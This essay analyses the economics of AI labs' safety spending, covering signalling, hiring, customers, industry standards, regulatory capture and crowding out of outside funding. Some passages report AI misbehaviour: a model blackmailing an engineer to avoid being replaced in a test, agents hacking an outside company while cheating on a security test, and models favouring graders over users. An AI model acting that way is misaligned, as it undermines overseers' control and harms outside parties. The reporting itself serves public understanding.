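
Any lab can easily publish principles and pledges, so they are weak evidence of which labs are careful. Opening internal records to an inspector is a better signal because it is riskier for a careless lab, where the inspector is more likely to find something embarrassing.

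Judging labs by their safety benchmark results instead of their spending can mislead, because many safety scores rise with models' general ability and the computing power used to train them. Ren and colleagues (2024) found this in *Safetywashing* by comparing scores on many safety benchmarks with general ability across dozens of models. A lab could therefore train a bigger model for commercial reasons and present the higher score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" and urged researchers to measure properties that don't improve automatically as models become more capable.

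Many newer tests check for deception or sabotage, which do not necessarily decline as models become more capable. Grok 4.20 went along with misuse more often than the previous version. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI in which models could increasingly put a grader's preferences above users' instructions as reinforcement learning continued. A lab cannot count on a bigger model to score better on such tests, but good scores are still hard to interpret. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to tell from a test how a model will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary more when researchers test several AI systems working together.

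### Recruits who care about safety

Some researchers will accept lower pay for work they value. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern studied biologists who had several job offers after their postdoctoral training. He compared offers made to the same person because the best scientists tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom, which hides the effect in ordinary pay data. Employers that let scientists publish offered roughly a fifth to a quarter less than those that did not.

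A similar discount could pay for a good deal of alignment research. If a lab's 50 safety researchers, each paid $1 million a year, accepted 20% less for the freedom to publish, the lab would save $10 million a year, the whole cost of the technique in the example. But Stern's sample was small, and he measured a preference for open science, which researchers who make models more capable may share. His result doesn't show that people accept lower pay to work at a safer company.

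Researchers' moves between labs suggest that a reputation for safety helps with recruitment. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. Schulman and Vallone later made the same move. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers, reported in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. That figure covers engineers in general, and many may have moved for pay, for the work or because Anthropic was growing fast. A reputation for safety also doesn't guarantee that researchers will stay. Schulman soon left Anthropic, and according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), researchers who left the company in 2026 spoke publicly about existential threats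 from AI shortly before Amodei called for a slower pace.

Recruits are probably harder to fool than customers, because they can ask former colleagues whether a safety team gets the computing power its employer promised. But this only works if staff feel free to talk. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak, which OpenAI disputed. If he is right, the dismissals may put off some applicants, but they also make it harder for later applicants to learn what the company is like.

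A researcher with several possible employers can more easily leave a lab that neglects safety, so each lab has more reason to keep its safety staff content. But if several labs offer the same freedom to publish, none can use it to hire researchers for much lower pay. Hiring may also just move the same few experts between labs. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats a documentary's estimate that fewer than 200 people focus on AI safety. The true number is probably higher on a broad definition, but the pool is still small. A lab that hires from a rival's safety team therefore adds little to the world's research unless it gives the person better working conditions.

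### What customers will pay for

Customers notice everyday failures. A business whose AI assistant invents a refund policy will soon hear complaints and can look for another supplier. Askell and colleagues explain that buyers who know how safe a product is will pay less for a dangerous one or refuse to buy it, which gives its maker a reason to improve it. Buyers who cannot tell how safe a product is cannot adjust what they pay. Most users of an AI model are in this position when its worst failures are rare, much as airline passengers cannot check the software that flies the plane.

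Better information would not solve the problem for catastrophes, because customers share that risk with everyone else. Suppose a company worth $1 billion would lose everything in the catastrophe from the worked example. A technique that cuts the chance of that catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 is worth $10,000 to the company, even if it buys from a different lab. Its order will hardly affect whether a lab adopts the technique, so it does best to buy the cheaper product and free-ride on customers who insist on safety, much as labs free-ride on each other's research.

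Even for everyday failures, commercial pressure may distribute the cost inefficiently. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single AI provider that sells to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the cost. The provider has a reason to prevent such errors only because agencies will pay more for a safer model.

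The provider first decides how much data to use for safety training. It then negotiates a fee with each business. Each business can add safety training on its own data, and finally they compete for customers. Business *i* has a cost per sale of

$$c_i = a + \frac{b}{(d_i + d_P^{\,\rho})^{\theta}}$$

where *d*ᵢ is the business's own safety data and *d*ₚ is the provider's. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's data carries over to the business's work, and θ determines how quickly more data reduces accidents. The constant *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* sets the size of the extra accident costs.

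Competition leads the businesses to do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can win customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain to the agency but partly a loss to the others. The ratio of a business's own gain to the whole industry's gain from the same improvement is

$$\frac{2+\gamma(m-2)}{2-\gamma}$$

where *m* is the number of businesses and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With γ at 0.5, the ratio is 1.3 for two businesses, 2.3 for five and 4 for ten. Yet in the model, more competitors also mean lower sales and profits for each, so each has less reason to invest. A business in a crowded market can therefore do less safety training than it would with fewer rivals and still do more than the industry's joint profit justifies. Joint profit is also a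 narrow standard, since it leaves out harm to the public.

The provider, by contrast, may do too little training, because its training helps every business at once but it has to bargain for its share of the benefit. Suppose it charges a flat fee, has the same bargaining power as each business, and ρ is 0.5. If the businesses also do some training, the provider may use only a quarter as much safety data as would maximise the industry's profit. The final products are no less safe, because the businesses make up the difference, but each business pays separately for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. The businesses would be willing to pay the provider jointly to do more, but they negotiate with it one at a time.

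If the provider does so much safety work that the businesses add none of their own, its choice alone determines how safe the products are. It may then do too little or too much by the industry's standard, because competition between the businesses raises what each will pay for a safer model. Tsoy suggests that a regulator could subsidise the provider's safety work and recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit.

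Tsoy's main model suggests that business customers can push AI companies towards reliability without making them fund the research that would prevent a disaster. However, the model has only one provider, so it cannot show labs free-riding on each other, and Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risk.

### Credit for candour, and bad press

The reaction to Anthropic's blackmail findings shows how the same report can both help and hurt a lab. In the May 2025 test, Claude Opus 4 read emails suggesting that a company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair. The report drew alarmed news coverage. It also said the model was willing to report users to the authorities, and some readers thought Anthropic wanted this behavior, although Anthropic had listed it as a concern.

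A month later Anthropic published a similar test of 16 models from several companies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of trials, the same rate as Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. Only this comparison made it clear that Anthropic had suffered because it was the first to test for this behavior.

The damage does not seem to have lasted. Anthropic said that its annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August. Sales might have grown faster without the stories, but any loss of customers was too small to stop the company's growth. Specialists also noticed the candour, and the Future of Life Institute's index, which rewards disclosure, later gave Anthropic its highest grade. Candour therefore probably lost Anthropic little revenue, but the company sells mostly to businesses and already had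 a reputation for caution. A company that depends on nervous consumers might lose more.

In theory, silence about a test should also damage a lab's reputation, provided outsiders know the lab ran it. They would take silence as a sign of a bad result, so labs with middling results would publish to avoid being mistaken for the worst. But outsiders usually don't know which tests a lab has run when it is deciding whether to publish a safety technique. A common list of tests, perhaps drawn up by a standards body, would make silence easier to notice and keep the first lab to report a problem from looking like the only one that has it.

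### One lab's accident, every lab's reputation

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Much of the blame fell on OpenAI. California sued the company, and its attorney general counted 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But other labs also came under suspicion. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests too, and the US Federal Trade Commission began investigating the whole industry.

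When the public or a regulator judges all labs together, one lab's precautions protect the reputation of the rest. Suppose each lab has an independent 5% chance a year of an accident that would bring harsh rules for everyone. With four labs, the chance of at least one accident is 19%, and a lab that eliminates its own risk lowers the total only to 14%. With eight labs, the chance is 34%, and one lab can lower it only to 30%. As the number of labs grows, each has less control over the industry's reputation but more to gain from making the others careful. A shared reputation is a public good, though, so a lab may still leave the work of making others careful to someone else.

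US nuclear power companies faced this problem after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of it *Hostages of Each Other*, because a serious accident at any company's plant could have turned the public against them all. The institute's teams include experienced staff from other companies. It keeps its inspection reports from the public, but it tells the companies' chief executives how their plants compare, and the industry's insurer considers its ratings.

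The institute could also rely on a government regulator with the power to close plants. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. The institute then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, which helped force out its top executives. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer across the industry in the institute's first decade or so, though stricter regulation and more experience probably contributed. Nuclear companies also had less to lose than AI labs from helping each other, since most sold electricity in separate territories.

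The US chemical industry tried a weaker arrangement after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Its trade association required members to join a programme called Responsible Care and promise to follow codes on pollution and safety. In the early years, no outside checks were required, and the association did not expel companies that fell short. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied more than 3,000 plants from 1987 to 1996. They found that members reduced their pollution no faster than other companies, and by some measures more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to take part. Careless companies could easily make the promise, so membership did not show that a company was careful.

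Later evidence on accidents is more favourable. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that the programme substantially reduced accidents at members' plants. Perhaps the companies worked hardest on what the public would notice, since explosions are more likely to make the news than a slow decline in emissions. If AI labs respond in the same way, a shared reputation will encourage them to prevent visible incidents more than to study dangers that have not yet caused any.

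### Can outsiders now see how careful a lab is?

The White House accord of September 2026 resembles the early version of Responsible Care, since companies face no penalty for breaking their promises. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines (CNA, 2026). The companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026 and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027. They also aim to have an independent committee of each board meet by then to review compliance. The deadlines make it easier to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor is able to detect problems.

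Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by agreeing to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. Amodei made the pledge for Anthropic on 12 September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as the company's first partner. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. OpenAI named four smaller groups as partners in November.

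| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Anthropic pays; no settled rules on access or reporting |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can ask for redactions |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one training run, less than METR had proposed |
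| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The evaluators' independence varies. More than 100 researchers signed a letter on the day of Anthropic's announcement, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. They argued that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the lab it assesses and should never receive payment that depends on its findings. The partnership fails the first condition because Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics point to its ties with Anthropic's investors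 and staff. Transluce, also a nonprofit, is not accepting payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

OpenAI's evaluators will see much that outsiders normally cannot, including unreleased models and their full chains of thought. But Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it has less access than an employee would. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. None of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo's staff also have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Zvi Mowshowitz,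 in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That may be the most important omission for judging how careful a lab is.

Outside investigators may also have too little time, and a lab could open all its files and still reveal little if they couldn't read them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood researchers had six days on site in total when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. There was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than people.

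The evaluators' findings must then reach the public. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's (2026) report on GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. The new terms are better. Transluce controls the content of its report, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential material. The uncut version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI cannot demand that a finding be removed merely because it is unfavourable.

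Transluce will also publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and Apollo can explain how the limits affected its conclusions. In the signalling argument, these disclosures matter more than the announcement of the evaluation, because any lab can admit evaluators if it controls what they see, but a public list of refusals makes it harder to hide something. A refusal still proves little by itself, since a careful lab also has to protect customers' data and its own security. By early December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI was limiting the work to one part of one model's training, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

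Ranking the labs would require similar access to each of them. Anthropic and OpenAI came closest in the summer of 2025, when they tested each other's models. Each had a commercial reason to look hard for the other's faults, although each knew that the other would publish its findings too. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* notes that both had released newer models by the time they published the results. The evaluators of 2026 can study models before release, which should make their findings more timely, but they are asking different questions under different rules at the two companies. A researcher choosing between job offers, or a business choosing a supplier, could learn from their reports about particular dangers at one lab, but not which lab is more careful.

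## Publishing safety methods to shape industry standards

A lab that cannot prove it is more careful than its rivals may still profit from its safety work if every lab eventually has to do the same work. By the time a method becomes expected or required, the lab that published it has already paid to learn it and built it into its products, while its rivals may not have started. When a company gains an advantage by making its competitors' operations more expensive, economists call it "raising rivals' costs."

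Publishing a safety method makes it cheaper for rivals to adopt, but it can still raise some rivals' costs if the method becomes an industry requirement. Suppose a method costs $30 million to work out from scratch and $10 million to adopt from the published version. A rival that would have developed the method anyway saves $20 million, but one that would have done without it has to spend $10 million once a rule requires it.

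### When a costly rule helps the leader

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman set out the argument in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a short 1983 paper. A company that raises its competitors' costs can profit at once, even if they stay in business, whereas one that tries to ruin them by cutting prices has to lose money first and hope to recover it later. In one of the paper's examples, a small American coal company accused large ones of agreeing with the miners' union to impose high wages on the whole industry. The large companies used more machinery and fewer miners per ton, so high wages hurt them less.

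The leader usually has to pay something too. It gains only if the rule raises the market price or its own share of sales by enough to cover that cost:

$$\text{gain} = q\,\Delta P + m\,\Delta q - \Delta C$$

Here *q* is how much the leader sold before the rule, Δ*P* is the rise in price, Δ*q* is the extra sales it wins from rivals, *m* is its profit on each of those sales, and Δ*C* is what the rule adds to the cost of the leader's existing business.

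Suppose a required filter adds $1 a month to a small lab's cost of serving each customer, but only 40 cents to the leader's, because the leader has had years to tune it. If the small labs' costs set the market price, the price rises by $1 and the leader earns an extra 60 cents per customer. If the price rises by only 30 cents, the leader earns 10 cents less per customer, and its total profit falls unless it wins enough new customers.

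Much safety work costs about the same however many customers a lab has. A hypothetical requirement for tests, staff and audits that cost every lab $20 million a year would take 0.04% of revenue at a lab earning $50 billion and 10% at one earning $200 million. The large lab could recover the cost by raising its prices by 0.04%, if it lost no customers.

A fixed cost doesn't make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so it may not raise prices immediately. It helps a large lab mainly when small labs close or never start. If the small lab closes and three large labs split its $200 million of sales equally, with half of that as profit, each earns $33 million. After paying $20 million for the requirement, each is $13 million better off. With six large labs, each would earn only $17 million, which is less than the requirement costs. But if ten such small labs closed, each of the six would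 be $147 million better off. A large lab that already did the required work would gain in every case, because the rule would add nothing to its costs.

The temptation therefore grows with the number of small labs. It weakens when there are more large labs, partly because each of them can leave the lobbying to the others and still benefit from the rule.

The three large labs gain $13 million each whether or not the requirement prevents disasters. The public also benefits if the tests catch dangerous models, but if the tests are useless, customers are left with one fewer supplier. If the lab that developed the tests released free tools that cut the cost of complying to $1 million a year, the small lab could afford to stay in business. The public would then benefit without the developer of the tests winning any customers.

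A rule can benefit both the public and the company behind it, so the company's profit alone is weak evidence against the rule. Outsiders can learn more by checking whether the practice reduces danger and whether the publisher has released what its rivals need to comply cheaply. It is a bad sign if the publisher opposes an exemption or a cheaper method that would protect the public just as well.

### Seat belts and refrigerants

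In 1959 Volvo began selling cars with a three-point seat belt designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin. By the usual account, which comes largely from Volvo, the company then let every other carmaker use its patent for free. Two Americans, Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven, had patented a three-point belt in 1955, but Bohlin's was easy to fasten with one hand.

Volvo also published evidence that the belt worked. In 1967 Bohlin reported that in 28,000 accidents involving Volvos, no belted occupant had died below 60 miles an hour, while unbelted occupants had died across the whole range of speeds. The United States required shoulder belts in the front seats of most new cars from 1968, and its road safety agency now estimates that they cut the risk of death for people in those seats by about 45%. Volvo gained a reputation for safety that it still advertises, but the rule probably gave it little cost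 advantage, because a belt costs any large carmaker about the same.

The chemical company DuPont had more to gain from a rule. It was the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. After two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, DuPont resisted most limits for over a decade. It backed international limits in 1986, a year before governments agreed the Montreal Protocol. In March 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs, weeks after its chief executive told US senators that this was unnecessary.

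Historians disagree about why. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont saw a commercial opportunity. CFCs had become a cheap commodity, and DuPont was better placed than smaller producers to develop substitutes that would sell for more. Edward Parson, in his 2003 history of the ozone agreements, doubted that DuPont had a decisive lead. The company had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, and large competitors were working on similar chemicals. DuPont also made its 1988 promise days after an expert panel reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere, which suggests that science mattered too.

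Both explanations may be partly right. New evidence made limits likely, and once DuPont expected them, it had reason to prefer limits strict enough to create a market for the substitutes. Whatever DuPont's motives were, the agreement ended nearly all production of CFCs, and the ozone layer is recovering. Scientists could confirm this by measuring the atmosphere. AI safety policies have no comparable test, which is one reason arguments about them so often turn to the companies' motives.

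### From one company's policy to state law

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the documents now known as frontier safety frameworks. It promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Other labs followed, and governments then took up the practice:

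| Date | Step | Main promise or requirement |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Pause if safeguards fall behind a model's abilities |
| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Do not release or further develop models above set levels of risk |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Add safeguards when models reach certain abilities |
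| May 2024 | Seoul commitments, signed by 16 companies | Publish a framework by February 2025 |
| February 2025 | Frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and others | Varies by company |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect | Large developers must publish a framework and follow it |

Anthropic hoped that competitors would copy its policy, and they did, but its example was only one of the reasons. METR, then called ARC Evals, was promoting the same idea, and the British government had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

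Other companies could easily copy the document because each could set its own thresholds and choose its own tests. California's SB 53 also leaves those choices to the companies. The law applies in full only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train very large models, and most of the leading labs already had frameworks when it took effect. Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill, therefore gained little from the law requiring OpenAI and Google to have frameworks.

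The law is a poor example of large labs using a rule against small ones. If the hypothetical $20 million requirement had the same revenue limit, the $200 million lab would pay nothing, and any lab it covered would pay less than 4% of its revenue. New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027. Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would also make published frameworks compulsory, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Its plan adds independent evaluation and a regulator that could impose large penalties, but does not yet specify which companies it would cover.

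The promise to pause was the part of Anthropic's policy most likely to put it at a competitive disadvantage. The Seoul signatories made a similar promise, agreeing not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds, but nobody could enforce it. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others carried on. California's law allows a company to change its framework like this, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

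The rewrite is poor evidence of Anthropic's motives. A company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have no use for a promise that slowed only itself, but a company that sincerely wanted a slower race might also give up on stopping alone, since most of the safety benefit would go to others. The rewrite does show that publishing a costly commitment had not been enough to make it a standard that Anthropic could rely on its rivals to meet.

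On 30 November Amodei proposed making something like the old pledge compulsory for everyone. Under his plan, the US government could block the training or use of a model if its safeguards had not kept up with its abilities, according to *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), an article from the Greek technology news site InfoCom. Labs would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would probably slow the leading labs the most, because they have the best models for that work.

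Anthropic has accepted some delay while its rivals remain free to go faster. InfoCom reports that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next advanced model by at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and that it plans to try its own waiting period. That period is only 14 days, much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. The delays suggest that Anthropic is not simply trying to slow others down, though they also show that it will do much less alone.

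Some of Amodei's other proposals would raise rivals' costs. He wants the US to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off China's remote access to data centres. He argues that a larger American lead would give American companies room to be more careful. That lead would also weaken some of Anthropic's competitors, including the three Chinese labs that it accuses of copying Claude. In this case, outsiders can't judge the safety argument by the commercial benefit, because both depend on the same lead.

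### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may not wait for a law before setting safety standards. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing a standards body before Amodei first called for coordination on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work three days after his essay, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed an industry-funded standards body in July.

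The companies are modelling their organisation on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by them. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support outside groups that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, and define what labs must do to keep their voluntary commitments, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. It would also set qualifications for independent auditors. The working group has not settled whether the Authority should test models itself. The US government already does some testing through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but some members of the group think the center has too few resources.

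The membership rules are also undecided. The Authority would write the criteria for which models need evaluation. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round. They could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. The group had considered leadership candidates from both the Trump and Biden administrations but had not approached all of them.

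American brokers generally have to join FINRA by law, and a government agency supervises it. By contrast, the three labs plan to start the Authority without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they have not explained how they would enforce the standards. Without a regulator to support it, the Authority would resemble the chemical industry's early programme more than the nuclear industry's institute, which had one.

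The labs asked for a public overseer. The White House drafted an executive order to create a joint public-private body, but the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it, as 李 reports. Officials then told the three labs to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) still listed a body modelled on FINRA as one of several proposals in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. The White House accord offers another route, because its signatories, including Meta, agreed to meet regularly to set standards, as Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* notes.

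### Is this regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry or its leading companies bend regulation to serve their own interests. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser, has made this charge most persistently. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article on a partisan site that shares his view.

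Amodei replied that month that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also pointed to California's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue, which Anthropic had supported. The exemption is the stronger argument, because a start-up can be both a customer and a future competitor.

Sacks's objection is more convincing when a rule has no such exemption. After Amodei's November proposals, Sacks argued that large labs can absorb fixed costs that do not suit the many small custom models businesses now use, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. In October he had attacked a draft bill that he says Anthropic wrote. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing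 operations as a frontier model. OpenAI probably passed that mark with GPT-4 in 2022. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed limit will cover more companies each year, including some far behind the leaders.

But a limit based only on revenue would miss a small company that builds a dangerous model. Safety advocates worry especially about open models, since users can remove their safeguards. A rule could instead exempt models that do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, if those tests were cheap. Labs that care mainly about safety should welcome that exemption, unlike labs that want to burden their small rivals.

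Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, is more concerned about who writes the rules. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he agrees that AI needs guardrails but calls the plan a cartel. He compares it to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 1975 decision to recognise three credit-rating agencies without publishing criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to mortgage securities that failed in the financial crisis. The commission had recognised several other agencies in between, but mergers brought the number back to three. Gomez's comparison still identifies a real danger, because the labs would help decide who may audit them, and the auditors would probably depend on the labs for income.

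*Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that Gomez wants governments to set the rules in consultation with industry. He also objects to loosening antitrust law so that the leading labs can coordinate. Cohere competes with all three, so Gomez has a commercial interest too. But Cohere signed the Seoul commitments and published its own framework, which suggests that he doesn't oppose safety standards in general.

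Meta could easily pay $20 million a year, so its opposition needs a different explanation. Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). A rule that required labs to monitor users or screen a model's answers might add little to Anthropic's costs, since its customers reach Claude through Anthropic's own servers. But some of Meta's models are open, and a developer can do neither once people run an open model on their own computers. Such a rule could therefore shut open models out of the market, whatever the size of the developer.

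The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, so they would benefit commercially from such a rule. The rule might also be justified if some abilities are too dangerous to release without a way to control their use, and independent tests could help to establish whether a particular model has them. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences whether a competitor's model passes it. The three labs would have this power even if all their standards were sensible.

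Other critics fear that the labs will write standards that are too weak. David Robinson, who recently left a leading role in OpenAI's safety work, called the White House's voluntary approach "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new public agency to protect competition and enforce safety tests. Amodei partly agrees. He welcomes voluntary agreements but argues that the law has to bind every company, because a single one that abandons its promises can put the public at risk. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause even when they follow the new rules. A company looking mainly for protection would be more likely to ask for immunity in return for complying.

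The charge of regulatory capture is weakest against California's law, which spares small companies and requires little of large ones that they weren't already doing. The charge is harder to judge for the Authority because the labs haven't settled the most important terms. If the three founders alone vote on thresholds and approve auditors, they could keep a competitor's model off the market without justifying the decision to outsiders. If they publish their tests, base the thresholds on measured abilities, and give open-model developers and the public a vote, it would be much harder for them to use the standards against rivals.

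## Whether outside funding replaces the labs' own spending

Governments and foundations can pay for alignment research without waiting for labs to agree on standards. But a lab that can use the results for free may spend less of its own money on the research, which economists call crowding out. At worst, a grant changes who pays for the research but not how much of it gets done.

### Why a grant may add no research

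The theory starts from the neutrality result described earlier, that moving money between contributors to a public good doesn't change the total contributed. Warr (*The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, 1983) proved this three years before Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, and showed that it holds even if some contributors value the good much more than others do.

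To see why, suppose each lab divides its budget between alignment research and everything else, and cares how much research exists but not who paid for it. Call the total amount of research *G*. Once a lab knows *G*, it knows how much the next dollar of research is worth to it, and that determines how much it wants to spend on everything else, *f*ᵢ(*G*). Add up all the labs' budgets to get *Y*, and whatever they don't spend on research must go on everything else:

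$$Y - G = \sum_i f_i(G)$$

The individual budgets have dropped out of the equation, so *G* depends only on their total.

A government that taxes the labs to pay for research also just moves their money around. Each lab reduces its own research spending by the amount of its tax. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian analysed this crowding out in *On the private provision of public goods* and proved the neutrality result more generally. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019) review the work that followed in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* and stress that the result holds only among people who keep contributing. Warr's proof also covers only one public good at a time.

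A foundation's grant is different because it brings in new money. Lecture notes from an MIT economics course show that contributors fully offset an outsider's money only if their demand for the good doesn't rise with their wealth. The earlier model of *N* labs has this property. Suppose four labs together spend $100 million on research that all of them can use in full. They stop there because another dollar of research would be worth less than a dollar to any of them. If a foundation pays for $40 million of the same research, they need to spend only $60 million to reach that point:

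| Outside grant | Labs' own spending | Total research |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100m | $100m |
| $40m | $60m | $100m |
| $100m | $0 | $100m |
| $140m | $0 | $140m |

If the grant is $100 million or less, it saves the labs money and adds no research. The foundation has in effect paid for whatever the labs do with their savings, which might be training more capable models. Above $100 million, the labs have no alignment spending of their own left to cut, so each additional dollar adds a dollar of research. A small funder therefore has more reason to worry about crowding out than a very large one.

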